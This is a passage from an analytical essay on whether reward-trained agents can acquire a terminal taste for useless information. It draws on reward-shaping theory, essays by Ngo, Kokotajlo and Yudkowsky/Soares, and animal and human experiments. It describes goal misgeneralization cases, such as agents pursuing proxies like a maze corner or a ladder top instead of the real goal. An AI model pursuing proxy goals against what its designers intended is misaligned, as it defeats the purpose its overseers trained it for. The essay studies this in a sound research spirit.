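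Grześ gives a more extreme example. An agent can end an episode in one of two states. The first gives no reward but has a potential of 1,000, and the second gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10. With the bonus included, the agent prefers the first state whenever γ is above about 0.1. Treating the potential as zero wherever an episode ends removes the final term, so the best policy is the same as without the bonus.

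In the two-door example, this correction gives the agent β at the end of the episode for every bit it still doesn't know. An agent that takes the hint gets 0.39β at once and 0.61β at the end, while one that skips it gets all of β at the end. The total is the same either way, so the agent no longer has a reason to give up reward for a useless hint.

Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, showed how to convert most bonuses for curiosity or novelty into a form that leaves the best policy unchanged. An agent can still collect the bonuses during an episode, but an adjustment at the last step cancels them. Lidayan and colleagues object that this adjustment is inappropriate for a bonus meant to measure the value of information, because what an agent learns in one episode can still be useful in the next. The objection matters for meta-reinforcement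 learning, where an agent keeps its memory through a block of episodes. Making the adjustment only at the end of the block, when the program clears the memory, would avoid the problem in that setting.

The theorems describe the best policy, but training may not find it. When Zintgraf and colleagues added bonuses, their agents learned to climb the mountain, although climbing was already the better strategy. A bonus can therefore change what an agent discovers without changing which behaviour is best.

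An intrinsic reward can also leave no trace in the agent's final behaviour. Lidayan and colleagues gave an agent 100 levers, one of which earned 10, and added an intrinsic bonus based on the number of different levers tried so far. The agent tried more levers than it did without the bonus, then settled on pulling the correct one at every step. Another agent, given a continuing intrinsic bonus for varying its pulls, kept switching between the correct lever and useless ones. The first agent's final behaviour alone would not have shown that its training had rewarded exploration.

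### What behaviour can say about reward

Watching an agent throughout learning may not reveal its motive either. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora compared two agents that learn to estimate how much reward will follow each action. One receives potential-based bonuses, while the other receives none but starts with different estimates, set according to the same potentials. Wiewiora proved that the two agents make the same updates throughout learning, and that they behave indistinguishably under a broad class of rules for choosing actions.

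If the potential measures how much the agent knows, the first agent is rewarded for knowing more, while the second starts out expecting more reward from situations in which it knows more. This is close to the difference between a terminal value and a mistaken expectation, yet the two agents behave identically. The proof applies to agents that are still updating their estimates, so it is only an analogy for a network with frozen weights.

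Researchers face the same difficulty in inverse reinforcement learning, where they try to infer a reward function from behaviour. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends the result of Ng and colleagues by describing every change to a reward function that leaves the best policies the same in a given task. If two reward functions differ only by such a change, even unlimited observations of the best policies in that task cannot distinguish them. Combining behaviour from several tasks can reduce the ambiguity, because a change that leaves the best policies the same in one task may alter them in another. For instance, the bonus for all bits has no effect when the two doors give different rewards, but it has one when they give the same reward and the final potential is uncorrected.

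The same paper points out that the remaining ambiguity matters for some uses of the inferred reward and not for others. We don't need to know an agent's β to predict how often it will buy hints at the training price, but β may be the most important thing to know when predicting whether it will keep buying hints once they become useless. An experiment that separates the motives therefore has to include situations where they lead to different choices, and training may contain few or none.

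### How a small taste could cause a large loss

Since training can leave a small β in place, it matters how much harm a small β could do. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, study a related problem, in which a reward function treats something useful as if it were good in itself. In their example, an agent moves between three states. It spends most of its time in a common state, which gives no reward, and has only a small chance of leaving at each step. When it leaves, it enters an intermediate state, where it receives a reward of −1 per step. It can stay there or move on to a goal state, which gives a large reward, and then return to the common state.

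The intermediate state gives a bad reward but has a high value because it leads to the goal. Suppose the goal gives a reward of 20 and the agent has a 1% chance of leaving the common state at each step. A full circuit then takes 102 steps on average and earns 19, or about 0.19 per step. Expected future reward is about 18.6 higher from the intermediate state than from the common state.

If a designer mistakenly uses a reward function that is 90% true reward and 10% value, the intermediate state gives about +0.96 per step, while a full circuit averages only about 0.21. An agent that maximises this function will stay in the intermediate state forever. Its true reward will be −1 per step, the worst average possible in this environment. With these numbers, 7% value would be enough to cause the same failure. Marklund and colleagues prove that mixing in any fixed proportion of value, however small,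 has this result if the goal's reward is large enough and the chance of leaving the common state is small enough.

They attribute such mixtures partly to the way programs learn reward functions from human choices. People often choose something because of what it will lead to, and a program that ignores this may conclude that they like the thing itself. In one experiment they discuss, an agent with a learned reward function played the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. It climbed to the top of a ladder on the way to a key and stayed there, because the function rewarded it for being close to success.

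The agent in the example maximises the wrong reward function, whereas the agents in the two-door task train on the right one. An agent trained on the true reward would lose 1 at every step it stayed in the intermediate state, so training would discourage it from staying. A learned taste could survive only if it lost the agent little reward during training, and the example gives no reason to think such a taste would form. Marklund and colleagues also prove their theorem only for the three-state example, and they say their definition of mixing is probably too strict for real settings.

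A taste that an agent can satisfy repeatedly is still dangerous when the real goal gives reward only rarely. The two-door task limits this danger because there is only one bit to learn about the ball. An agent with a β of 0.256 would give up at most 0.256 of reward per round to learn it. But suppose the agent in the three-state example could instead watch a new coin toss at every step. It would value the one bit from each toss at 0.256, while the full circuit earns only 0.19 per step, so it would watch coins forever.

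Agents with explicit bonuses have failed in a similar way. Forbes and colleagues cite an experiment in which an agent received a reward for visiting places where it was bad at predicting what would happen next. It got stuck in front of a screen showing random images, which always gave it something new to predict.

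## What are the arguments for and against useful information-seeking becoming a goal?

Training on extrinsic reward can leave an existing preference for information in place if the preference barely reduces reward, but people disagree about whether such training would create one. The arguments on both sides are mostly informal, and many come from essays about future AI systems. The disagreement is about whether a network learns to pursue something that nearly always helps regardless of whether it helps, or only while it does.

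### Information arrives before reward

An agent that has to find a document may take fifty actions before it earns any reward, whereas each search returns something at once. One argument for a learned taste starts from this difference in timing:

1. Training links an action to its consequences more easily when they come soon and often.
2. Information usually follows a search sooner and more often than reward does.
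3. A network will therefore learn to pursue information before it learns which information leads to reward, and it may keep the earlier lesson.

But the training algorithm gives credit only for reward, so in the simplest kind of training it makes no difference that the hint came first.

The argument is stronger for temporal-difference methods, which learn from changes in expected reward. Suppose the agent still seldom buys hints, but part of the network already predicts a reward of 0 without a hint and 0.7 with one. When a hint arrives, the predicted total rises by 0.6 after subtracting the hint's price, and the algorithm can reinforce the purchase before the agent opens a door. This signal is also steadier than the reward itself, because the rise in predicted reward is the same every time, while following a hint brings +1 or −1, with a standard deviation of about 0.7.

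Even then, the algorithm reinforces buying a hint because of the reward expected to follow, regardless of how much information the hint contains. To conclude that the agent values information for its own sake, we also have to assume that its reward estimate is crude and rises whenever a hint arrives, even when both doors give the same reward. That is plausible if training included few such rounds. But an agent that overestimates the reward a hint will bring has a mistaken expectation. The timing of the reinforcement could explain why it keeps buying hints, but not why it would still want one after working out that the hint can't affect its reward.

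### "Find out" as the simpler rule

A second argument is that training may favour the rule "find out when unsure" because it is simpler than working out what each fact is worth. Many policies can earn the same reward in training, and the AI researcher Richard Ngo notes in *Value systematization* (2023) that networks tend to settle on simple ones. Designers often strengthen this tendency, for example by penalising large weights. To apply the formula for the value of information to a question with ten possible answers and ten available actions, an agent needs 110 expected rewards, one for each action after each answer (100) and one for each action with no answer (10). The cruder rule needs only a measure of uncertainty. If it earns nearly as much reward, training may not go beyond it.

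In *What goals will AIs have?*, Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues discuss an experiment in which a small network learned to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always near the top right corner. When the experimenters put the cheese elsewhere, the network went past it to the corner. "Go to the corner" and "get the cheese" had earned the same reward in training, and "go to the corner" was apparently easier to learn. Kokotajlo and colleagues suggest that an AI might similarly develop a "curiosity drive", because learning important things is often useful.

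The maze can equally serve as evidence against curiosity, since the network learned something very specific there. In the two-door task, "press the hint button" is simpler than "find out where the ball is" and earns the same reward. Kokotajlo and colleagues themselves raise the objection that goals like curiosity are a rather narrow class among the things that correlate with reward. Ngo also describes value concretization, in which further training narrows a broad value. For example, an AI that has learned to acquire resources, and then trains where money is the only resource, may end up wanting only money if that is simpler. An interest in finding things out could likewise narrow to a habit of using one search tool.

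Varied training favors a general rule such as "find out" over a specific one such as "press the button", because the hint may come from a button in one task, a window in the next and a passer-by in a third. But Ngo points out that a rule's simplicity depends on the concepts an agent already uses to predict the world. A network that already predicts the reward from each action has most of what it needs to judge whether an answer could change its choice, so "find out when the answer could change what I do" may be hardly more complicated for it than "find out".

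### Learned value that outlasts its cause

A signal for reward can itself become rewarding, which psychologists call conditioned reinforcement. For example, a rat that hears a click before every delivery of food will later press a lever that produces only the click. Informative states also tend to come before reward, so they might acquire learned value in the same way. An agent would then keep seeking them until it learned that they no longer led to reward.

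Such value usually fades when the reward stops. Gordon Allport's *The Functional Autonomy of Motives* (1937) gives the familiar example of a dog that stops salivating at a bell unless food sometimes comes with it. The same might happen in the two-door task if both doors start giving the same reward, which makes hints useless. Suppose an agent estimates that a hint is worth 0.7, gives up 0.1 in reward for each one, and lowers its estimate by a tenth after each useless hint. It takes hints while its estimate is above 0.1, so it takes 19 useless hints, loses 1.9 in reward, and stops with its estimate at about 0.095. Since it no longer takes hints, it never learns that they are worth nothing, and it would start taking them again if it had to give up only 0.05 for each one.

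Learned value can therefore survive wherever the agent has stopped testing it, but this does not seem to make the value terminal. The 0.7 is a forecast of reward from the door, so an agent that still acts on it after the doors have changed is wrong about what reward to expect.

Arbital's *Terminal versus instrumental goals / values / preferences* warns that adding up instrumental values along a chain of events can count the same value twice. An agent would make this error, and begin to treat a means as an end, if it counted the 0.7 as a benefit of the hint in addition to the 0.7 it expected from the door. The three-state example of Marklund and colleagues involves the same error. Conditioned reinforcement alone doesn't require it, because an agent can use a forecast of reward to guide its choices without also counting the forecast as reward.

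### Allport's account of acquired motives

Allport thought that people often turn means into ends. In what he called functional autonomy, a motive that first served another purpose comes to sustain itself, and its remaining link to that purpose is "historical, not functional". A sailor who went to sea to earn a living may still crave the sea after becoming a wealthy banker. A student who takes a course because it is compulsory or meets at a convenient hour may become absorbed in the subject for life. Allport thought that curiosity, if it is not innate, must be an acquired motive as strong as an instinct.

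The activity continues after its original purpose is gone, so he inferred that it no longer depends on that purpose. That inference is fair, but the activity may depend on something else. The banker may enjoy the sea air, and the student may have found that he is good at the subject and that people admire him for it. People have many sources of reward, so when an activity loses one, another can sustain it. A network trained only on task success has no second source of reward to take over.

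Some of Allport's animal cases are closer to that situation. Rats that learned a habit when hungry often performed it when full. Others, trained on a long and difficult path, kept using it for a time after they had learned a short one. In one study, an experimenter irritated rats' ears with collodion, a liquid that dries to a film. A month after the experiment began, the ears looked healthy under a microscope, but the rats were still cleaning them a great deal. These cases show that behaviour can outlast its cause, but habit explains all three at least as well as a new goal does.

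Allport knew that behaviourists would offer explanations of this kind. One of them had suggested that an angler who always fished on fine days might feel like fishing whenever the barometer in his city home was high. Allport replied that such a theory doesn't explain why a motive, once aroused, leads a person to find ways around obstacles and suppress competing impulses. This is much like testing whether the agent in the two-door task walks to the window when the button fails. Allport offered no evidence that the rats would have passed such a test.

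The psychologist William McDougall raised a different objection. If means can become motives, a habit should gain force as practice perfects it, but people rarely walk or get dressed for the sake of it. Allport agreed and amended his thesis so that only unfinished tasks and half-learned skills become motives in themselves. A novice driver is eager to master the car, but once driving is automatic, he drives to get somewhere. An interest lasts if nobody can complete it. Allport's examples include the wish to learn, because its problems are never completely solved.

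Buying the hint is a perfected routine by the end of training, so on Allport's amended view it should have no motivating force of its own. An agent that keeps meeting new questions looks more like the scholar, and might go on seeking information for its own sake. But Allport explained the scholar's persistence by the tension that unfinished work creates in a person, and it isn't clear what would play that part in a network trained on extrinsic reward.

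### Curiosity among an AI's first values

Ngo makes a similar proposal about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do tasks in a wide range of fields. He expects such systems to learn, early in training, values closely connected to the strategies that bring high reward, including curiosity, obedience, honesty and gaining access to more tools. Because finding things out is useful almost everywhere, unlike reaching the corner of a maze, systems with very different training could all end up with some form of curiosity.

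Ngo gives too little support for the step from strategy to value. He defines a strategy as something with only instrumental value, which an agent will typically discard once it stops being useful, although he doubts that motivations divide cleanly into strategies and values. He doesn't explain why finding things out would become a value when so many other useful strategies presumably remain strategies.

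Ngo's main subject is value systematization, in which an agent comes to treat its existing values as special cases of a simpler and broader one. He suggests that curiosity, gaining tools and stockpiling resources might merge into a desire for power over the world. The agent would then value information only as a means again, and would have no reason to give up anything for a fact that brought it no power. He describes a person who values honesty for itself, becomes a utilitarian, and starts lying whenever it is useful. He acknowledges that the whole account is speculative.

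Kokotajlo and colleagues considered how likely it is that goals correlated with reward in training would feature prominently in the behaviour of an imagined future AI. Three of them gave estimates of 50%, 80% and 50%. We can infer little about curiosity from these estimates, because the category also covers accidental goals, such as wanting to push up any score counter on the screen. The imagined AI's training also includes enforcing a set of written principles, so it isn't trained on reward for task success alone.

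### Calculating what information is worth

The simplest counterargument is that seeking needless information takes time and reduces reward, so training penalises agents that do it. The two-door calculations showed that this penalty is tiny when the taste for information is weak. Kokotajlo and colleagues add that training has a finite number of steps, and the situations that would expose any goal other than reward may be too rare to matter.

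*Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a capable agent doesn't need curiosity. Exploring is useful because some information is valuable, and an agent can estimate that value and act on it. A separate desire to know would add nothing useful, just as enjoying opening car doors wouldn't make anyone a better driver. It could even do harm, for instance by distracting the agent with useless puzzle games.

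One difficulty is that some discoveries are valuable in ways nobody could have calculated, as when a curious person digs at an odd patch of soil and finds treasure. According to the supplement, an agent can learn from such cases that strange things are sometimes worth investigating. It can then adopt a policy of always investigating odd noises, but checking discoloured soil only when that takes little effort, and revise the policy as results come in.

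This is a good argument that effective exploration doesn't require curiosity, but it leaves open whether training produces curiosity anyway. *If Anyone Builds It* concedes that language models may get some instrumental strategies mixed into their terminal values, and that an AI rewarded early on for exploring at random may develop its own desires about information. The supplement is mostly about superintelligence, and it predicts that a superintelligence would replace any such drive with a more efficient calculation.

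That expectation seems to conflict with another example in the same essay. An AI that wants only titanium cubes refuses to turn itself into one that wants happiness, because fewer cubes would result. By the same reasoning, an agent that truly valued finding things out would refuse to replace that value with a calculation of how useful information is, because it would then learn less of what it wanted to know. A footnote allows for this exception by limiting the pressure towards efficiency to AIs that don't prefer the emotional way of doing things. The replacement argument therefore works for a drive that the agent already regards as a tool.

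Calculation also takes effort, so an agent with limited computing power will rely on shortcuts. Ngo mentions that an agent can "cache" an instrumental goal, pursuing it by default without rederiving it each time. A commenter on his essay argues that people, unlike an ideal agent, forget which of their goals are terminal and so drift into valuing what began as a shortcut. A network with similar limits could come to value looking things up in the same way. But the shortcut is still only a habit until the agent has had reason to review it and keeps giving something up to follow it.

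### Goals that dissolve with their purpose

*Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* observes that people rarely lose track of plans they devised themselves. They don't usually drive to the supermarket for chocolate if they know the chocolate is gone. Even a strong desire to get to the supermarket doesn't leave them with a lasting attachment to supermarkets. If an agent seeks information in the same way, as a means to something else, it should lose interest as soon as it sees that the information can't help.

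There is some reason to expect capable agents to give up a means when it stops working. Nate Soares (So8res, 2023) argues in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* that the ability to complete long tasks goes together with wanting things in a behavioural sense. He counts an AI as wanting an outcome if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles. An agent can hardly do so if it clings to means that no longer work. A research assistant that kept consulting a database after learning that the data were corrupt would often fail, so training on long tasks should favour agents that give up failed means.

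But the shopper made the plan and knows what the trip is for. A trained network may never have worked out that it needs a hint to win. In the two-door task, reward directly strengthened buying the hint, and the explanation for that behavior lies in the training history, much like Allport's "historical" link. If nothing in the network represents the reason for buying hints, learning that they no longer help it win won't stop it from buying them.

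We also can't infer from Soares's argument which outcomes an agent will want. An agent that wanted both the right answer and the information it found along the way could be as persistent and successful as one that wanted only the answer, as long as the two goals rarely conflicted.

One counterargument is that an agent might lose a taste for useless information if that taste never changed a decision in training. According to another comment on Ngo's essay, an agent could save computation by deleting any value that its other values always outweigh, and Ngo himself suggests that training might prune unused circuits. This argument holds only if something else in the network already makes the agent buy useful hints. If the taste itself makes the agent buy them, pruning it would reduce reward.

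### Agents that keep learning and agents with frozen weights

Allport's sailors and rats went on learning throughout their lives. Many trained networks do not, and this changes what persistence can tell us.

If an agent's weights keep updating on extrinsic reward, every useless hint lowers its reward and makes buying slightly less likely. Given enough rounds, this can remove the tendency to buy useless hints, whether it comes from habit, a mistaken expectation that they will help, or valuing information for its own sake. This may be slow, however, and early training can still matter. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied over 100 sequences of training tasks and tested the resulting agents in more than 250 unfamiliar environments. They found that goals learnt early can persist and influence later ones. If the same is true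 of information-seeking, an agent that first trained where looking always helped might carry the tendency into tasks where it helps less. An agent that receives no reward after its release also has no signal from which to unlearn the tendency.

An agent with frozen weights can adjust its behavior only through its memory. If its training included tasks with useless hints, it may have learned to notice them and stop buying. If hints were always useful in training, it had no occasion to learn this, and it may keep buying however many useless hints it sees. Ten thousand useless purchases by such an agent would not show a stronger attachment to hints than ten, because its way of responding can't change, whereas the same record would be remarkable in an animal that was still learning.

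Clearing an agent's memory can also make it repeat a mistake it had corrected. Suppose an agent with frozen weights needs five useless hints before it stops buying them, and its memory is cleared every ten rounds. It will buy hints in half of all rounds for as long as it runs. If its weights were still updating, it could learn to stop sooner.

### When information-seeking should persist

The price of information and the variety of the training tasks determine how much an agent loses by seeking information indiscriminately. Suppose a signal at the start of each round tells the agent whether both doors pay the same. The best policy buys the hint only when they differ, while a crude policy buys it every time. Their average gains per round, compared with never buying, are:

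| Price of hint | Rounds in which both doors pay the same | Gain, best policy | Gain, always buying |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 10% | 0.621 | 0.620 |
| 0.01 | 50% | 0.345 | 0.340 |
| 0.01 | 90% | 0.069 | 0.060 |
| 0.1 | 10% | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| 0.1 | 50% | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 90% | 0.06 | −0.03 |

When a hint deducts little reward and tasks are nearly uniform, the crude policy of always taking the hint gives up less than 0.2% of the possible gain, so replacing it would barely increase reward. Both sides should expect an agent trained this way to keep taking useless hints. When each hint deducts 0.1 and hints are useless in 90% of rounds, always taking them is worse than never taking them, and an agent can gain from hints only by attending to the signal.

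Limited reasoning also makes persistence more likely, but it makes a terminal value harder to establish. A network that can't connect the signal to the worth of the hint may keep buying out of habit or incompetence, so continued buying is stronger evidence of a terminal value when the network can make that connection.

The two sides therefore disagree most about a capable agent that trained on varied tasks where it had to give up reward to get information. On Ngo's account, curiosity might be one of its values, and it could keep giving up reward for answers it knew were useless. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right about how capable agents seek information, it should stop as soon as it works out that an answer is useless.

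## Has selection for success produced a taste for useless information?

Natural selection favours animals that survive and reproduce, much as training favours networks that earn reward. Neither process favours knowledge itself. Yet rats will cross an electrified grid to explore a new space, and monkeys will press a bar to look out of a window. If selection for success gave these animals a taste for information, training on reward alone might do the same for a network.

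Both examples come from Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, who built a framework for studying how selection could produce such tastes. It has two searches, one inside the other. In the inner search, an agent learns by trial and error during its lifetime to maximise some reward function. The outer search tries many reward functions, lets agents learn with each one in a range of environments, and keeps the function whose learners score best on fitness, a number that stands in for reproductive success:

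$$r^* = \arg\max_{r}\; \mathbb{E}_{E,h}\,[F(h)]$$

Here $h$ is the life history of an agent that learns with reward function $r$ in environment $E$, and $F(h)$ is its fitness. One of the candidates rewards the agent for fitness itself, so the winning reward function must do at least as well as that one. It can do better if the agents are poor enough at learning.

An early example comes from *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009), which simulated an agent that gained fitness only by eating but could not eat while thirsty. Of the 3,240 reward functions tested, every one that beat the best purely fitness-based function penalised thirst. Drinking added nothing to fitness directly, but the search over reward functions had made it rewarding in its own right because it allowed the agent to eat.

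### Boxes and worms

In the first of the 2010 paper's two experiments, an agent lived in a grid of 36 squares with boxes in two of the corners. A closed box held food, which escaped unless the agent ate it within one step of opening the box. Open boxes closed again at random, after ten steps on average. The boxes stayed in the same corners throughout an agent's life, but their positions varied between lives. Each meal added one to the agent's fitness. Singh and colleagues tried 54,000 reward functions, which could depend on whether the agent had just eaten and on whether the boxes were open, half-open or closed.

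In one version, the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life, so nothing the agent did in the first half could raise its fitness at the time. The best reward function still favoured opening boxes. A hungry agent usually received −0.05 per step, but only −0.01 when a box was half-open, which happened just after the agent opened it. Agents with this reward function ran back and forth between the empty boxes and learned the way between them. They were ready when the food appeared, and ate more over their lives than agents with the best fitness-based reward.

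The agents benefited from this play by learning from it, but they were rewarded for opening boxes. An agent that already knew the way perfectly would have received the same reward for opening another box. The outer search had therefore produced a taste for opening boxes, an activity that happens to be informative, and not quite a taste for information itself.

The second experiment comes closer to curiosity. The agent lived in a small grid with three dead-end corridors and a worm at the end of one of them, which it could see only from the same square. When it ate the worm, another appeared at the end of a different corridor. The candidate reward functions combined a reward for eating with a reward for novelty:

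$$r = w_{\text{food}}\times[\text{just ate}] + w_{\text{novelty}}\left(1-\frac{1}{c}\right)$$

$c$ is the number of steps since the agent last took the same action in the same situation. The novelty term is therefore zero for an action the agent has just repeated and close to 1 for one it has not taken for a long time.

| Reward function | Weight on food | Weight on novelty | Worms eaten in 10,000 steps |
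| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Food only | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| No reward (random behaviour) | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

An agent rewarded only for food ate about one worm in its life, far fewer than an agent that moved at random. It planned its actions using a model of the grid that it learned as it went along. Because the model was built on the assumption that the current observation contained everything relevant, the agent couldn't take into account where it had already looked. It kept expecting food where it had once found some, and got stuck. The novelty reward made the agent search the corridors systematically despite this faulty assumption.

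An agent with a better memory and model could have worked out where to look from the food reward alone. Singh and colleagues conclude that a major function of intrinsic rewards is to compensate for an agent's limitations, such as a short life or an inability to represent its environment. Potential-based bonuses could not have compensated for this agent's limitations, because they leave the best policy unchanged, and the best policy under its faulty model was to stay stuck.

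A taste acquired this way can outlast its usefulness. Suppose a worm reappeared at the same spot on every step. An agent with the best reward function would receive 0.147 per step for staying there and eating, but about 0.94 for an action it had last taken 20 steps earlier, so it would leave the food and wander around the grid.

Singh and colleagues included the novelty term among the candidates because they expected exploration to help. Their experiment is therefore good evidence that selection will favour a taste for novelty when one is available, but weaker evidence that selection would produce that taste if researchers had not supplied it.

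### Learned rewards that stop encouraging exploration

Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, gave the outer search more freedom by using a neural network as the reward function and letting it take the agent's entire history as input. They trained this network over many lifetimes to maximise the extrinsic reward agents collected. Each agent started with a random policy and learned only from the network's rewards.

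In one task, agents had to find an invisible goal, which stayed in the same place for all 200 episodes of a lifetime. The learned reward encouraged them to visit new places until they found the goal, and then to go straight back to it. Two hand-designed curiosity bonuses continued to draw agents elsewhere even after they had found the goal.

Another task had three objects, with rewards that stayed fixed for a lifetime. The reward for A was between −1 and 1, for B between −0.5 and 0, and for C between 0 and 0.5. A new agent is just as uncertain about B as about C, but B can never be better than C, so finding out exactly how bad B is can't improve the agent's choices. The learned reward encouraged agents to try A and C and then return to the better one. It discouraged them from visiting B throughout. (Since B's reward is never positive, there was a second reason to avoid it.)

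An outer search for success can thus produce a reward that roughly follows the value of information. Two differences from the worm experiment probably explain why. Exploration stopped being useful once Zheng and colleagues' agents had found what they needed, but it stayed useful in the worm experiment because the worm kept moving. Their reward network could also use the agent's history to detect when exploration had stopped being useful, while the novelty term in the worm experiment depended only on how recently the agent had taken an action.

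Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, proposes a related test that would place agents with hand-designed intrinsic rewards in an environment with limited resources. They could not sustain some of the unproductive behaviour that such rewards often cause.

### Monkeys and pigeons

Animal experiments provide evidence of what evolution produced. Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka (2009), in *Midbrain dopamine neurons signal preference for advance information about upcoming rewards*, trained two rhesus monkeys to choose between coloured targets by looking at one. A few seconds after either choice, the monkey received about 1 ml of water or 0.04 ml, with equal odds. One colour led to a symbol that revealed which amount was coming, and the other led to an uninformative symbol. One monkey chose the informative colour about 80% of the time, and the other almost always did.

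To test whether the monkeys wanted the warning only so they could prepare their mouths and enjoy the water more, Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka added a second symbol that always revealed the amount 1.5 seconds before the water arrived. The choice now affected only how early the monkeys found out, but they still preferred the informative colour. When the experimenters swapped the meanings of the colours, the monkeys switched to the newly informative one, so they were not just in the habit of choosing a particular colour.

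The experimenters also recorded 47 presumed dopamine neurons, which respond when rewards are better or worse than expected. Neurons that signalled the expected amount of water also responded more strongly to the informative target than to the uninformative one. In these monkeys, the prospect of information seems to have affected the same reward signal as the prospect of water. But the monkeys did not have to give up water for the information, so the experiment did not measure how much they valued it.

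*The modulation of savouring by prediction error and its effects on choice* (Iigaya, Story and colleagues, 2016) describes an experiment in which four pigeons chose between an option that always led to food and one that led to food half the time. If a bird chose the gamble, a signal immediately showed whether food was coming. The longer the birds had to wait for the food, the more they preferred the gamble, although it halved the amount they could expect. Iigaya and colleagues also mention experiments in which pigeons preferred a 20% chance of food with informative signals to a 50% chance without them.

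The first of these results is hard to explain as a dislike of uncertainty, because the birds could have avoided all uncertainty by choosing the certain food. A taste for information gain would explain why they chose the gamble, which offers one bit of information while the certain option offers none. It would not explain why they preferred the gamble only when the wait was long, since the signal carries one bit regardless of the wait. The birds may also have mistakenly expected the signal to be useful, and experimenters cannot tell them that it isn't.

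### People who pay to know sooner

*Intrinsic Valuation of Information in Decision Making under Uncertainty* (Bennett, Bode and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment in which 40 people played a lottery. In each round, they had equal odds of winning 20 cents or nothing, and the experimenters told them that they could not influence the outcome. During an 18-second wait for the result, they watched five cards turn over one at a time. They could choose a set of cards whose colours revealed the result or a set whose colours meant nothing. The informative set cost 0, 1, 3 or 5 cents, which they paid only if they won. At 5 cents, choosing it reduced their expected winnings for the round from 10 cents to 7.5.

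Participants chose the informative cards in 44% of rounds and sacrificed an average of 2.9% of their available winnings. If each price came up equally often, they must have paid for information in at least a quarter of the rounds in which it wasn't free. They bought less as the price rose, and the effect was large (a partial η² of 0.63, on a scale from 0 to 1). Their interest in the cards did not change significantly over the seven blocks, though it might have fallen if they had been buying by mistake and gradually realised it. In a second experiment, another 40 people chose the informative cards 43% of the time and sacrificed an average of 2.8% of their available winnings.

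All the participants found out the result at the end of the round anyway, as an agent does in the original two-door task, so they were paying to spend less time in doubt. Someone who valued the information equally whenever it arrived would not have paid anything.

Bennett and colleagues therefore favour a model that includes a penalty for time spent uncertain. It fitted the choices of 37 of the 40 participants better than a model in which people value information only for its usefulness. But the comparison was rather one-sided, because under the second model people had no reason to buy the information. The better fit also doesn't rule out other reasons people might have wanted to know early.

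People will accept pain to get useless information. *When knowledge hurts* reports that participants accepted strong pain in nearly half of trials to learn the result of a predetermined coin flip early.

*A neural mechanism for conserved value computations integrating information and rewards* reports that people were willing to pay an average of 1.06 cents for information about uncertain outcomes and 0.72 cents when the outcome was already certain. Information about a certain outcome tells the buyer nothing, so uncertainty explains only about a third of the higher price. The rest may reflect a habit of choosing the informative option or a failure to check whether there was anything to learn. Researchers who offer information only about uncertain outcomes could easily mistake this behaviour for a desire to know.

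### Enjoying good news

Iigaya and colleagues offer an explanation in which animals place no value on information. Looking forward to something pleasant, such as a holiday, is itself enjoyable. Economists call this savouring, and its counterpart for unpleasant outcomes is dread. Iigaya and colleagues propose that surprising news intensifies both. In their model, the value of a signal is

$$Q = \eta\, V_{\text{anticipation}} + V_{\text{reward}}, \qquad \eta = \eta_0 + c\,|\delta|$$

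where $\delta$ measures how much better or worse the news is than expected, and the constant $c$ (unrelated to the count in the worm experiment) sets how much a surprise intensifies anticipation.

For example, suppose food is worth 1 to a pigeon, and savouring it over a long wait adds another 1. Food that was certain from the start is then worth 2. After a 50% gamble, the news that food is coming is a pleasant surprise, which might raise the savouring from 1 to 4. If the signal for no food counts as zero, the gamble is worth (1 + 4)/2 = 2.5, so the pigeon should take it. Over a short wait, savouring might add only 0.1 to the certain food and 0.4 after a surprise. The certain food would then be worth 1.1 and the gamble only 0.7. The birds' behaviour during the wait also suggests that surprise matters. Some pecked enthusiastically after good news about a gamble but were quieter after choosing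 the certain food.

Iigaya and colleagues tested their savouring explanation on 14 heterosexual men, who had an even chance of seeing an erotic picture after a wait. The men could find out immediately whether the picture was coming or wait to see. They had no clear preference when the wait was 2.5 or 7.5 seconds, but preferred to find out immediately when it was 20 or 40 seconds. A second experiment with 31 men produced the same pattern. A dislike of uncertainty would also predict this pattern, because a longer wait means more time in doubt. The results therefore favour savouring over a simple taste for information, but not over a dislike of uncertainty.

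Bad news should help to separate the explanations, because someone who wants to know should want to hear bad news as well as good, while someone who savours good news and dreads bad news may prefer not to find out. When Iigaya and colleagues fitted their model to the men's choices, they estimated that a missing picture was about as unpleasant (−0.84) as a picture was pleasant (0.85). On their account, the men were indifferent over short waits because dread after bad news cancelled the pleasure after good news. Changing how long pigeons waited after a signal for no food did not affect their choices, which suggests that the pigeons felt no such dread. However, none of these subjects avoided information, and the men's dread is mostly inferred from the model.

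Other findings support different explanations. Bennett and colleagues cite an experiment in which people preferred early to late information about an electric shock they couldn't avoid. Learning early that a shock is coming gives people more time to dread it, so this preference looks more like a dislike of uncertainty, although some of them may have hoped for reassurance. In the pain experiment, people wanted to know the result of the coin flip more when the average prize was higher and when the two prizes were further apart. A coin flip always carries one bit, so a taste for bits explains neither effect. A dislike of uncertainty could explain the effect of the gap, but savouring predicts the effect of the average.

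If people buy information so that they can savour good news while they wait, they do not value the information for its own sake. A dislike of uncertainty is harder to classify, because information is by definition what reduces uncertainty, and giving up food to end one's doubts is hardly different from giving up food to know. The experiments leave little doubt that some animals and people sacrifice food or money for information that cannot bring them more of either, but it is much less clear whether they want the information itself.

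### Does the comparison with evolution hold for trained networks?

Some of the evolutionary argument applies to trained networks. Training, like evolution, can leave a wasteful tendency in place if it rarely matters. A network with limited memory may also need a crude rule for exploring, just as the worm-hunting agent did.

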